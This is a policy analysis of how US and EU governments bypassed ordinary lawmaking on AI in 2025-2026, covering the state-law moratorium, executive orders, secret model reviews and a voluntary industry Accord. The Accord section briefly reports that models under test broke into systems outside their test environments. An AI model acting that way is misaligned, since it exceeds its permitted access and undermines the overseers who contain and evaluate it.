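Most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them by refusing to end it, which is called a filibuster. Reconciliation, which Congress created in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget, limits Senate debate to 20 hours. Senators then vote on amendments one after another, and a simple majority can pass the bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the package without any Democratic votes.

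In return, senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. This restriction, the Byrd rule, was a problem for the moratorium because forbidding states to regulate AI neither raises nor spends much federal money. Cruz, by then chairman of the full Commerce Committee, dealt with it by making the ban a condition of a grant.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* describes the revised version, under which the federal government would spend $500 million on deploying AI and its supporting infrastructure. It would administer the money through BEAD, an existing program of about $42 billion for extending broadband. A state that accepted any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its restrictions on AI for ten years. Because states could decline the money and keep regulating, the committee called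 the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate".

Split evenly, the $500 million would give each state $10 million, a small sum for giving up a decade of lawmaking. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the much larger broadband grants at risk. If she was right, refusing would have cost states far more.

The committee based its case for the measure on China and speed, arguing that America risked "ceding its dominance in the global AI race" unless Congress acted soon. It said that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would slow companies down, and that no single state should set rules for everybody. It also argued that every American deserves a voice in shaping AI. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because residents of a state that took the money would have lost their voice through the state legislature without gaining any new rules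 from Congress.

The committee said the moratorium would last ten years because that was the period over which the government could spend the money. The length therefore came from budget procedure and had nothing to do with AI. It was this length that Amodei objected to, arguing that nobody could know what rules states would need so far ahead.

The House deliberated little on the moratorium. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in mid-May. About a week later, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation, where Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a moratorium. The House approved the whole package the next day by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had.

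The measure met more resistance in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but she then withdrew her support. Early on July 1, during votes on amendments, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

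*You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) presents the vote as an overwhelming rejection of preemption without federal standards. But the opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because the moratorium was certain to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who voted to remove it would have accepted a different form of preemption, and several were soon working on one.

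Still, the provision survived as a few pages of a tax bill only until senators had to vote on it separately, when they rejected it. Reconciliation had shortened the debate but left the Senate able to remove the provision.

### The defense bill

Within months, supporters of preemption were looking for another bill to carry it. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws. They hoped to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against the armed forces, so it attracts provisions that might not pass alone.

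Describing AI as a race with a military rival also makes a defense bill seem a more fitting place for a measure to preempt state AI laws. But the laws at stake included ones about chatbots that encourage self-harm and the impersonation of real people, which have little to do with defense. Dorsey cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed adding preemption to the bill and 19% supported it.

In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place to preempt state AI laws. Trump issued an executive order against those laws on December 11, and the following week Congress finished passing the defense bill without preemption.

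Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey used the race with China to argue against preemption. She argues that winning depends on how many people use AI, and that China can compel its citizens to use it while the United States has to persuade its own. She reports that 83% of people in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, and argues that regulation would build trust among Americans. Her evidence is fairly weak because it consists largely of polls about what would make people trust AI, and people often use products they say they distrust. But her recommendation to set federal standards before preempting conflicting state laws does not depend on those polls.

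### Would fewer rules help to win?

Thierer made the fullest case for the moratorium. He told the subcommittee that American developers were caught between overzealous European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates, and that this would weaken the country against China. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He asked members to imagine a founder in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and liability threats.

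He denied that a moratorium would leave consumers unprotected. Laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive practices already apply to AI, states could still pass rules that treat all technologies alike, and Congress could add national rules. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a broad AI law and regretted its complexity, also endorsed a federal moratorium.

States introduced far more AI bills than they passed. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which counted 107 state AI laws passed in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states had acted against AI-generated sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 had dealt with political advertising. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers, and it had postponed them. Fu and Phillips-Robins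 concluded that conflicting state rules had not yet caused chaos, though they thought this could happen.

Thierer's argument also combines two groups of companies with different problems. The founder in the dorm room would struggle to pay for lawyers in fifty states, but is not racing China to build the most capable models. The companies in that race can afford the lawyers. Thierer may be right about the burden on small firms, but he has not shown that state laws would cause the country to lose its lead.

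The moratorium rests on the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues against it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal, but says the belief depends on three assumptions: that the lead gained from deregulation will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

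He rejects all three. On the first, he cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that a country that deregulates would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. On the third, he points to dangers that the missing safeguards would have prevented, such as cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about biological weapons and, eventually, AGI that nobody can control. If each country deregulates because it fears the other will, both end up more exposed, which is what his title refers to.

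An advocate of racing could reply to the first point that if leads are short, a country that slows down will lose its lead sooner, which may be a reason to hurry. A small gap on today's tests also doesn't show that a lead would stay small once AI was building its own successors. Abiri's second point relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, and he gives environmental standards too much credit when he claims they created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. His third point is the strongest, because some dangers, like a stolen model or an engineered pathogen, would harm the leading country whoever was in second place, and a faster pace does nothing to reduce them.

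Thierer mainly asks which level of government should regulate, while Abiri asks whether governments should regulate less in order to compete. Someone could agree with Thierer that one national rule is better than fifty state rules, and with Abiri that the rule should be strict. The 2025 moratorium offered no national rule, so supporting it meant siding with Thierer on the first question and against Abiri on the second.

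### The answer to the companies in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace and more government oversight. Congressional leaders had often invoked the race with China on behalf of these men's companies, and now had to respond to their call for a slowdown. Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

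Johnson was answering a more extreme proposal than Amodei's, since Amodei considered a complete halt infeasible and wanted tests and a managed pace. Johnson's two statements also conflict. He welcomed a voluntary slowdown by the companies but ruled out one required by statute, yet if slowing down would hand China the lead, either kind would do so. He was therefore defending the companies' right to decide, since the danger from China cannot explain why he treated the two differently.

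Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Few politicians have claimed so openly that the decision-maker can be trusted.

John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought by contrast that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead in the race, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On the night of the companies' appeal, he had spoken to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about their joint bill. Later in the month he told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that the threats were real and that the president was "not really dug in" against rules.

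Some House Democrats argued that because time was short, Congress itself should deliberate more. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that they asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. The request was refused.

Congress's procedures did not keep it from acting on AI in September 2026. The Associated Press noted that Congress and the White House had acted swiftly in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, both times with power divided between the parties. The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, cited other priorities and a tight calendar, and several senators said their party's weekly policy lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator. A Republican objection stopped his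 AI safety bill that month.

### The bills on offer

The most developed bill was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It grew out of a longer, broader draft that they had released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

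The bill would impose duties on developers that grow with their size. These include published plans for managing catastrophic risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee safety "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the security agencies. Still, the bill lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because it would preempt state laws.

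Thune and Klobuchar had not released their text by mid-September. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating over whether to require companies to show they are taking reasonable precautions against harm. This was the draft mentioned earlier, which would let the government block unsafe models but override state laws. OpenAI supported the talks most strongly. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. Cantwell, who opposed overriding state laws in return for a weak standard, produced her own framework for catastrophic risks.

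A third bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it". The bill would put into law a practice that officials can now drop at will. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch.

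On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

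A court hearing is a safeguard against a president using the power to punish a company he dislikes, which Amodei had worried about in June. But the draft would make the government prove the danger, whereas in aviation, Amodei's model for the law, the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. The company has most of the evidence about a new model, and "imminent" is a demanding standard for a harm nobody has seen before. The public learned what Anthropic was asking for from a leak, though companies often draft bills for legislators and this one could have become law only through Congress.

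### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see something like a mandate on AI and cite an exit poll in which a majority called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races, but he expects that within months the new majority will pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption.

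None of the bills had become law by early December. In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the two House committees that received it in July. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan plans new legislation on independent evaluation and on companies' liability for harm caused by their AI systems, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The election will probably make Congress less receptive to the limits that Anthropic's draft places on the government's power to block models.

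The new majority needs four Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the majority would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concludes that only a light-touch law can succeed because of the veto threat. Hashim thinks the election defeat may make Trump more willing to sign a strong law.

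Democrats also disagree over procedure. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. A single committee might move faster and understand the subject better, but it would take decisions away from members who already have the authority to make them.

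### When preemption is a bypass

Most of these bills would override some state law, but that alone does not mean they bypass deliberative institutions. The Constitution puts valid federal statutes above state ones, and every state has members of Congress who can argue and vote against an override.

Congress has preempted state law many times. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when it does so on a new technology, it usually supplies a federal rule, and that working out the rule helps Congress decide how much state authority to remove. On food labels, Congress set strict national requirements that states could enforce but not change. On car emissions in 1967, it overrode the states but let California seek a waiver. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field without creating a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Attaching the 2025 ban to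 a grant may have avoided both that problem and the Byrd rule.

Airlines are a harder case. In 1978 Congress cut back federal control of the industry and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, so that no government would set them. But Congress still deliberated, because it held years of hearings and debated the subject before deciding that competition would serve passengers better.

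The 2025 moratorium had problems beyond its lack of a federal standard. Its supporters argued that time was short and proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but left the question of federal rules for later. Congress had not examined the subject and decided that AI needed no rules, and the House voted before many members knew what they were voting on. The FRONTIER Act does much better. It is a separate bill with a federal standard and an expiry date, and it overrides state law only on the development of models, where Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for national rules is strongest. Critics can argue that its standard is too weak, but that is a different objection from saying that it evades debate.

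Past experience also gives little support to the claim that Congress must preempt early. When Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food took effect in 2016, Congress replaced it with a weaker national standard in less than a month. The arguments were familiar, since companies had been fighting such laws for years and about half the states had similar proposals pending. If a state AI law threatened a national industry, Congress could probably act in time, especially since many such laws don't take effect immediately.

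The temptation to put AI policy into must-pass bills did not end with the moratorium. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China in November, members of both parties tried to add tighter controls on AI chips to the year-end defense bill. One policy analyst suggested to Claims Journal that Democrats could get AI rules past Trump next year by inserting them into routine must-pass bills. Those rules might be far better than a ban on state laws, but members would again be voting on AI as part of a package that was very hard to reject.

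## Which shortcuts around ordinary lawmaking have governments taken?

While Congress argued over AI bills, two presidents issued executive orders, which are instructions to the officials who work for them. Sehgal (2026) explained in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont's legislators, that a president can write anything into such an order, but that it survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of presidential authority. That authority often comes from a statute that Congress passed long ago for another purpose.

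### The Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely because its capabilities were advancing so fast. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but it also imposed a duty on private companies. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* noted that developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also serve military or criminal ends, had to report to the government on their training runs, the security of the finished models and the results of safety tests. The duty applied from 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any model known at the time had used.

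Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute, to demand the reports. The act lets a president make factories fill defense orders first and gather information about the industries that defense depends on. Requesting information is one of the act's milder powers, but Congress wrote the act to keep the military supplied, and Biden was using it to find out whether a commercial product was dangerous. Republicans objected that he was regulating without a vote by Congress.

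The government later supplied some of the missing procedure. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly, and gave the public a month to comment. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

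In February 2026 the Defense Production Act came up again, for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company about three days to allow any lawful use. If it refused, he threatened to compel it under the act or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei made the threats public and refused, pointing out that one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

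Hegseth chose the label, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act lets a president rewrite an AI company's terms of use. After Anthropic sued, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand while it considered the case. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still fighting in October and warned investors that the dispute could hurt its reputation whatever the outcome.

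Hegseth said his concern was the military's freedom to act, and he did not need to claim that superintelligence was close. Even so, the episode shows a danger in seeking emergency powers for the sake of safety. Biden had used the act to learn about the risks of AI models, and a little over two years later Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a developer's safeguards.

### Power plants and data centers

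On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump declared a national energy emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, such a declaration lets a president use special powers contained in other statutes. Trump argued that the country produced too little energy, and that its ability to stay "at the forefront of technological innovation" depended on a reliable supply. AI was only part of his case, but three days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use the emergency to approve power plants for AI data centers himself, without years of waiting.

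In April 2025 the Interior Department cut its environmental reviews of energy projects to about 14 days for the shorter kind and 28 for a full impact statement, which had often taken years. A resident who hears about a project a month after its review starts has missed the entire review. The emergency declaration behind the change also left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the shortage was too severe to allow time for normal procedure.

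Legislators did get a chance to object. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a Democratic resolution to end the emergency, but the Interior Department had not yet shown how short the reviews would be. Fifteen states sued in May, arguing that no emergency existed.

Trump went further in July 2025 with an order on data centers, which Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* summarizes. The order opened federal land to data centers, told the Commerce Department to support large projects financially, and directed agencies to create new "categorical exclusions" from environmental review. A categorical exclusion is a finding that a class of projects normally does no significant harm, so individual projects in that class don't need a study. Agencies have long used these exclusions for routine work such as maintenance, but the July order covered data centers that would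 draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

Trump's order relied on existing environmental law, and its stated justification was American leadership in AI. An exclusion removes the federal environmental study and neighbors' chance to comment on it, but it does not remove a county's own zoning hearing. Biden had also used an executive order to help data centers, offering federal sites for them six days before he left office. Trump's order replaced Biden's.

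Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 24, 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, has the most dramatic language of any of these measures, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The text in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Energy Department to set up a computing platform for scientific research that draws on the department's laboratory supercomputers. This is much more ordinary than a crash program to build superintelligence, which is roughly what a congressional commission had recommended a year earlier. The department had 120 days to catalog suitable data sets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, and the administration hoped for advances in materials, semiconductors and energy.

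The Department of Energy already ran the laboratories covered by the Genesis order, and Congress decides how much they may spend. Officials hid the Manhattan Project's purpose from nearly all of Congress, whereas the Genesis order appeared in the Federal Register within four days. If the order bypassed Congress at all, it did so only because Congress wasn't consulted first.

### The order against state AI laws

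The executive order of December 11, 2025 is a much clearer case. It came after Republicans had failed to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to must-pass bills, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the White House had delayed a first draft of the order after it appeared in the press and met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans.

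Trump justified the order by describing the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" (Federal Register, 2025). The order concludes that it is "imperative" for the administration to check the most onerous state laws until Congress sets a national standard. Trump did not claim that superintelligence was near. In the same passage he placed the country in "the earliest days of this technological revolution", which if anything suggests that Congress had time to debate the matter.

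A president cannot override state law by signing an order. Congress can, and so can an agency acting within powers that Congress has given it. Trump therefore told several departments to put pressure on the states in different ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force with the sole job of suing states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of onerous laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
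- Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and government use of AI.

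These measures differ considerably in how much deliberation they avoid. A lawsuit has to persuade a judge, and the state gets to respond first. The broadband condition avoids more, because Congress created that program and set its terms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that tied federal money to states' AI laws, and five months later the president imposed a similar condition himself.

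The Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War. Several justices gave weight to Congress's earlier decision not to grant such a power. The comparison with Trump's order is imperfect, since a deleted provision is not a prohibition, and the order withholds the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". But the comparison does undermine the claim that Trump was filling a gap Congress had neglected.

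Experts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) thought the condition could face legal trouble but were not certain states would sue. The threat could work even if the condition is unlawful, because a governor who needs the money may drop a bill rather than spend years in court.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the order's language about dominance almost word for word. Colorado was the obvious target because its law was the only one Trump had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, and the federal government joined the case that month. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case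 Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), Proskauer said it believed this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The court then paused enforcement of the law, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

The Colorado law covered software used to decide matters such as who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job interview. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers," but whether a bank must check its lending software for bias has very little to do with which country first builds superintelligence. The department also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. That is a serious constitutional argument, but it does not depend on competition with China over AI.

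*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, with laws on chatbots used by children, on AI in hiring and on preventing catastrophes. Their bills had become narrower than earlier attempts. Levy attributes that mostly to governors who had found the broader bills too hard on the industry, so the order can have had only a small part in this.

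### An unpublished review of new models

By the spring of 2026, AI models could find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them, and the Trump administration wanted to see the most capable models before their release. Trump withdrew a draft executive order on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, and signed a version with a shorter safety review on June 2. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, while the final order asked for up to 30.

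The order gave several agencies 60 days to devise classified tests for identifying models that needed review, and let the National Security Agency make the final choice. It was not based on any new statute. Its stated policy was to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026), and it ruled out any mandatory license. But Arnold & Porter noted that it left open what would happen to a company that didn't take part. After Hegseth's actions against Anthropic that winter, companies might reasonably have questioned how voluntary participation was.

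The White House announced that it had finished the framework on August 1 but did not publish it. A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes the case as being about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026) gives the group's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without legislation or any other legal authority, and that officials have not even disclosed which companies take part.

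Allen writes for the plaintiff, and he may exaggerate the government's control, since the order denies agencies the power to license models. His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Officials have good reason to classify a test of how well a model can attack a power grid, but that reason does not apply to the names of the companies involved or the legal basis for the scheme. Allen also accepts that the government should test these models rigorously, so the dispute is about who can see and question the rules. Winning in court would get the group documents but would not give it a say in the rules.

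### September 29, 2026

Two weeks before the Accord, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same post, which Roll Call quotes, he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Together, these statements imply that Congress has already passed all the law AI requires and that the president decides when to use it.

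On the morning of September 29, Trump opened America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Hours later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that changes the government's name for AI. Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to put the new name into law. Officials had 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026).

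A president can rename things in government documents without bypassing anyone, though this name makes arguments about urgency harder to follow.

The Accord is one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. Each company should:

1. monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
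2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards.

The four layers would be a real improvement for a company that does none of this. The first addresses a known problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into systems outside the test. But the Accord creates no new legal requirement. The auditors report to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company can stop a release. The version first signed also had no deadlines.

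The urgency behind the voluntary controls came mostly from those failures. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) connects the signing to growing calls for tighter guardrails. In the Senate, Mark Warner was trying to meet the same calls with a bill to require safety testing before companies release new models. On September 24 he argued that the matter could not wait, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. A Republican objection stopped his bill, and bipartisan talks on a separate bill had stalled by the day of the signing.

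The White House signed the Accord, which gave opponents of legislation something to cite in their arguments, but Congress can still pass a law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which despite its name deals with AI in general. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) presents it as a follow-up to the White House meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the end of January 2027. IBTimes UK found the force's powers unclear.

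Putting the intelligence chief in charge makes some sense if the main worry is foreign hackers or stolen models. But it also puts AI policy where the public can see the least of it. Lori Trahan had wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety for this reason.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. In October his agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump was partly right that existing law already gives the government power over these companies, but it is mostly power to investigate after something has gone wrong, and officials choose whom to investigate. Anthropic warned investors to expect "disproportionate government scrutiny". Whether or not the company deserves the attention, a published statute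 with the same duties for everyone would give people less reason to suspect that officials had singled it out.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the Accord's first firm dates. Each company has to form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, though there is no penalty for missing the date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The administration could set such a schedule in an afternoon, which is an advantage over a statute. The drawback is that the companies choose and pay the people who will judge them, the same weakness Karpf had identified in Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators.

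The fourth layer, which depends on directors who can resist pressure, had already run into trouble by then. Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord for Nvidia, resigned as chief executive on November 12, days after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board announced on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. The reversal had nothing to do with model safety, but it is not encouraging that Trump, who relies on independent boards to police AI, persuaded one of them to change its mind within eight weeks of the signing.

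Institutions outside the White House may yet give the Accord some force. After the midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promises an independent audit and then hires a sympathetic auditor may have to explain the choice under oath to a congressional committee.

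### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Union took its shortcut at the drafting stage. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to rules on data, privacy and AI. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and these were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The package would postpone them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

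The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive by cutting their costs, and it argued that they could not comply by the August deadline with rules whose standards did not yet exist. Its argument did not involve superintelligence, even though its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said that May that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The delay did not affect the most capable general models, because the act's separate duties for their developers had already begun to apply in August 2025.

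The Commission would normally publish a full impact assessment for a change this large, estimating who gains, who loses and what the alternatives are. This time it issued a shorter staff paper and relied on a four-week call for evidence and earlier consultations. The Commission did face an August deadline, but the standards were visibly late by the spring of 2025, so it had time to produce a better assessment.

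Later that November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled on similar shortcuts in three other proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. She found that the Commission had skipped or compressed its own procedures without properly justifying the urgency, and called this maladministration. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft sustainability proposal. She cannot annul a law, and she made no finding about the Digital Omnibus. But her central complaint, that the Commission makes exceptions for urgency without saying what counts as urgent, applies quite well to the Omnibus too.

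In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states accepted the delay, but they set fixed dates instead of letting the dates depend on when the standards were ready. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's haste made the debate less informed than it should have been, but unlike the American condition on broadband money, it left the decision with the people entitled to make it.

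### The defense of acting by order

Defenders of the American orders can reply that Congress delegated most of these powers. It wrote the Defense Production Act and the National Emergencies Act broadly because it could not foresee every danger, and a president who uses them is following the law. This defense works well for Biden's reporting rule and fairly well for the energy emergency, which the Senate declined to end. It is much weaker for the broadband condition, and it hardly applies to the model reviews, for which the administration has not disclosed a legal basis.

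They can also say that somebody had to act because Congress had not. This argument is persuasive for the model reviews, since AI systems were breaking into computers in 2026, no federal law required anyone to test them first, and a voluntary review was better than none. But a president who uses this argument should not also be causing the delay. Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax and opposed new restrictions while senators from both parties were negotiating, which gave Republicans a reason to hold back. The argument fails for state laws, because Congress had considered a moratorium and the Senate had rejected it.

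The last defense of executive orders is that they are easy to undo. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule with a signature, and the next president can end Trump's orders the same way. Congress and the courts take longer to undo an order. As Sehgal explained to Vermont's legislators, Congress can pass a law that contradicts an order, but the president who issued the order would have to sign it. Without that signature, opponents have to override a veto, so a president who acts first can keep a policy that most legislators oppose.

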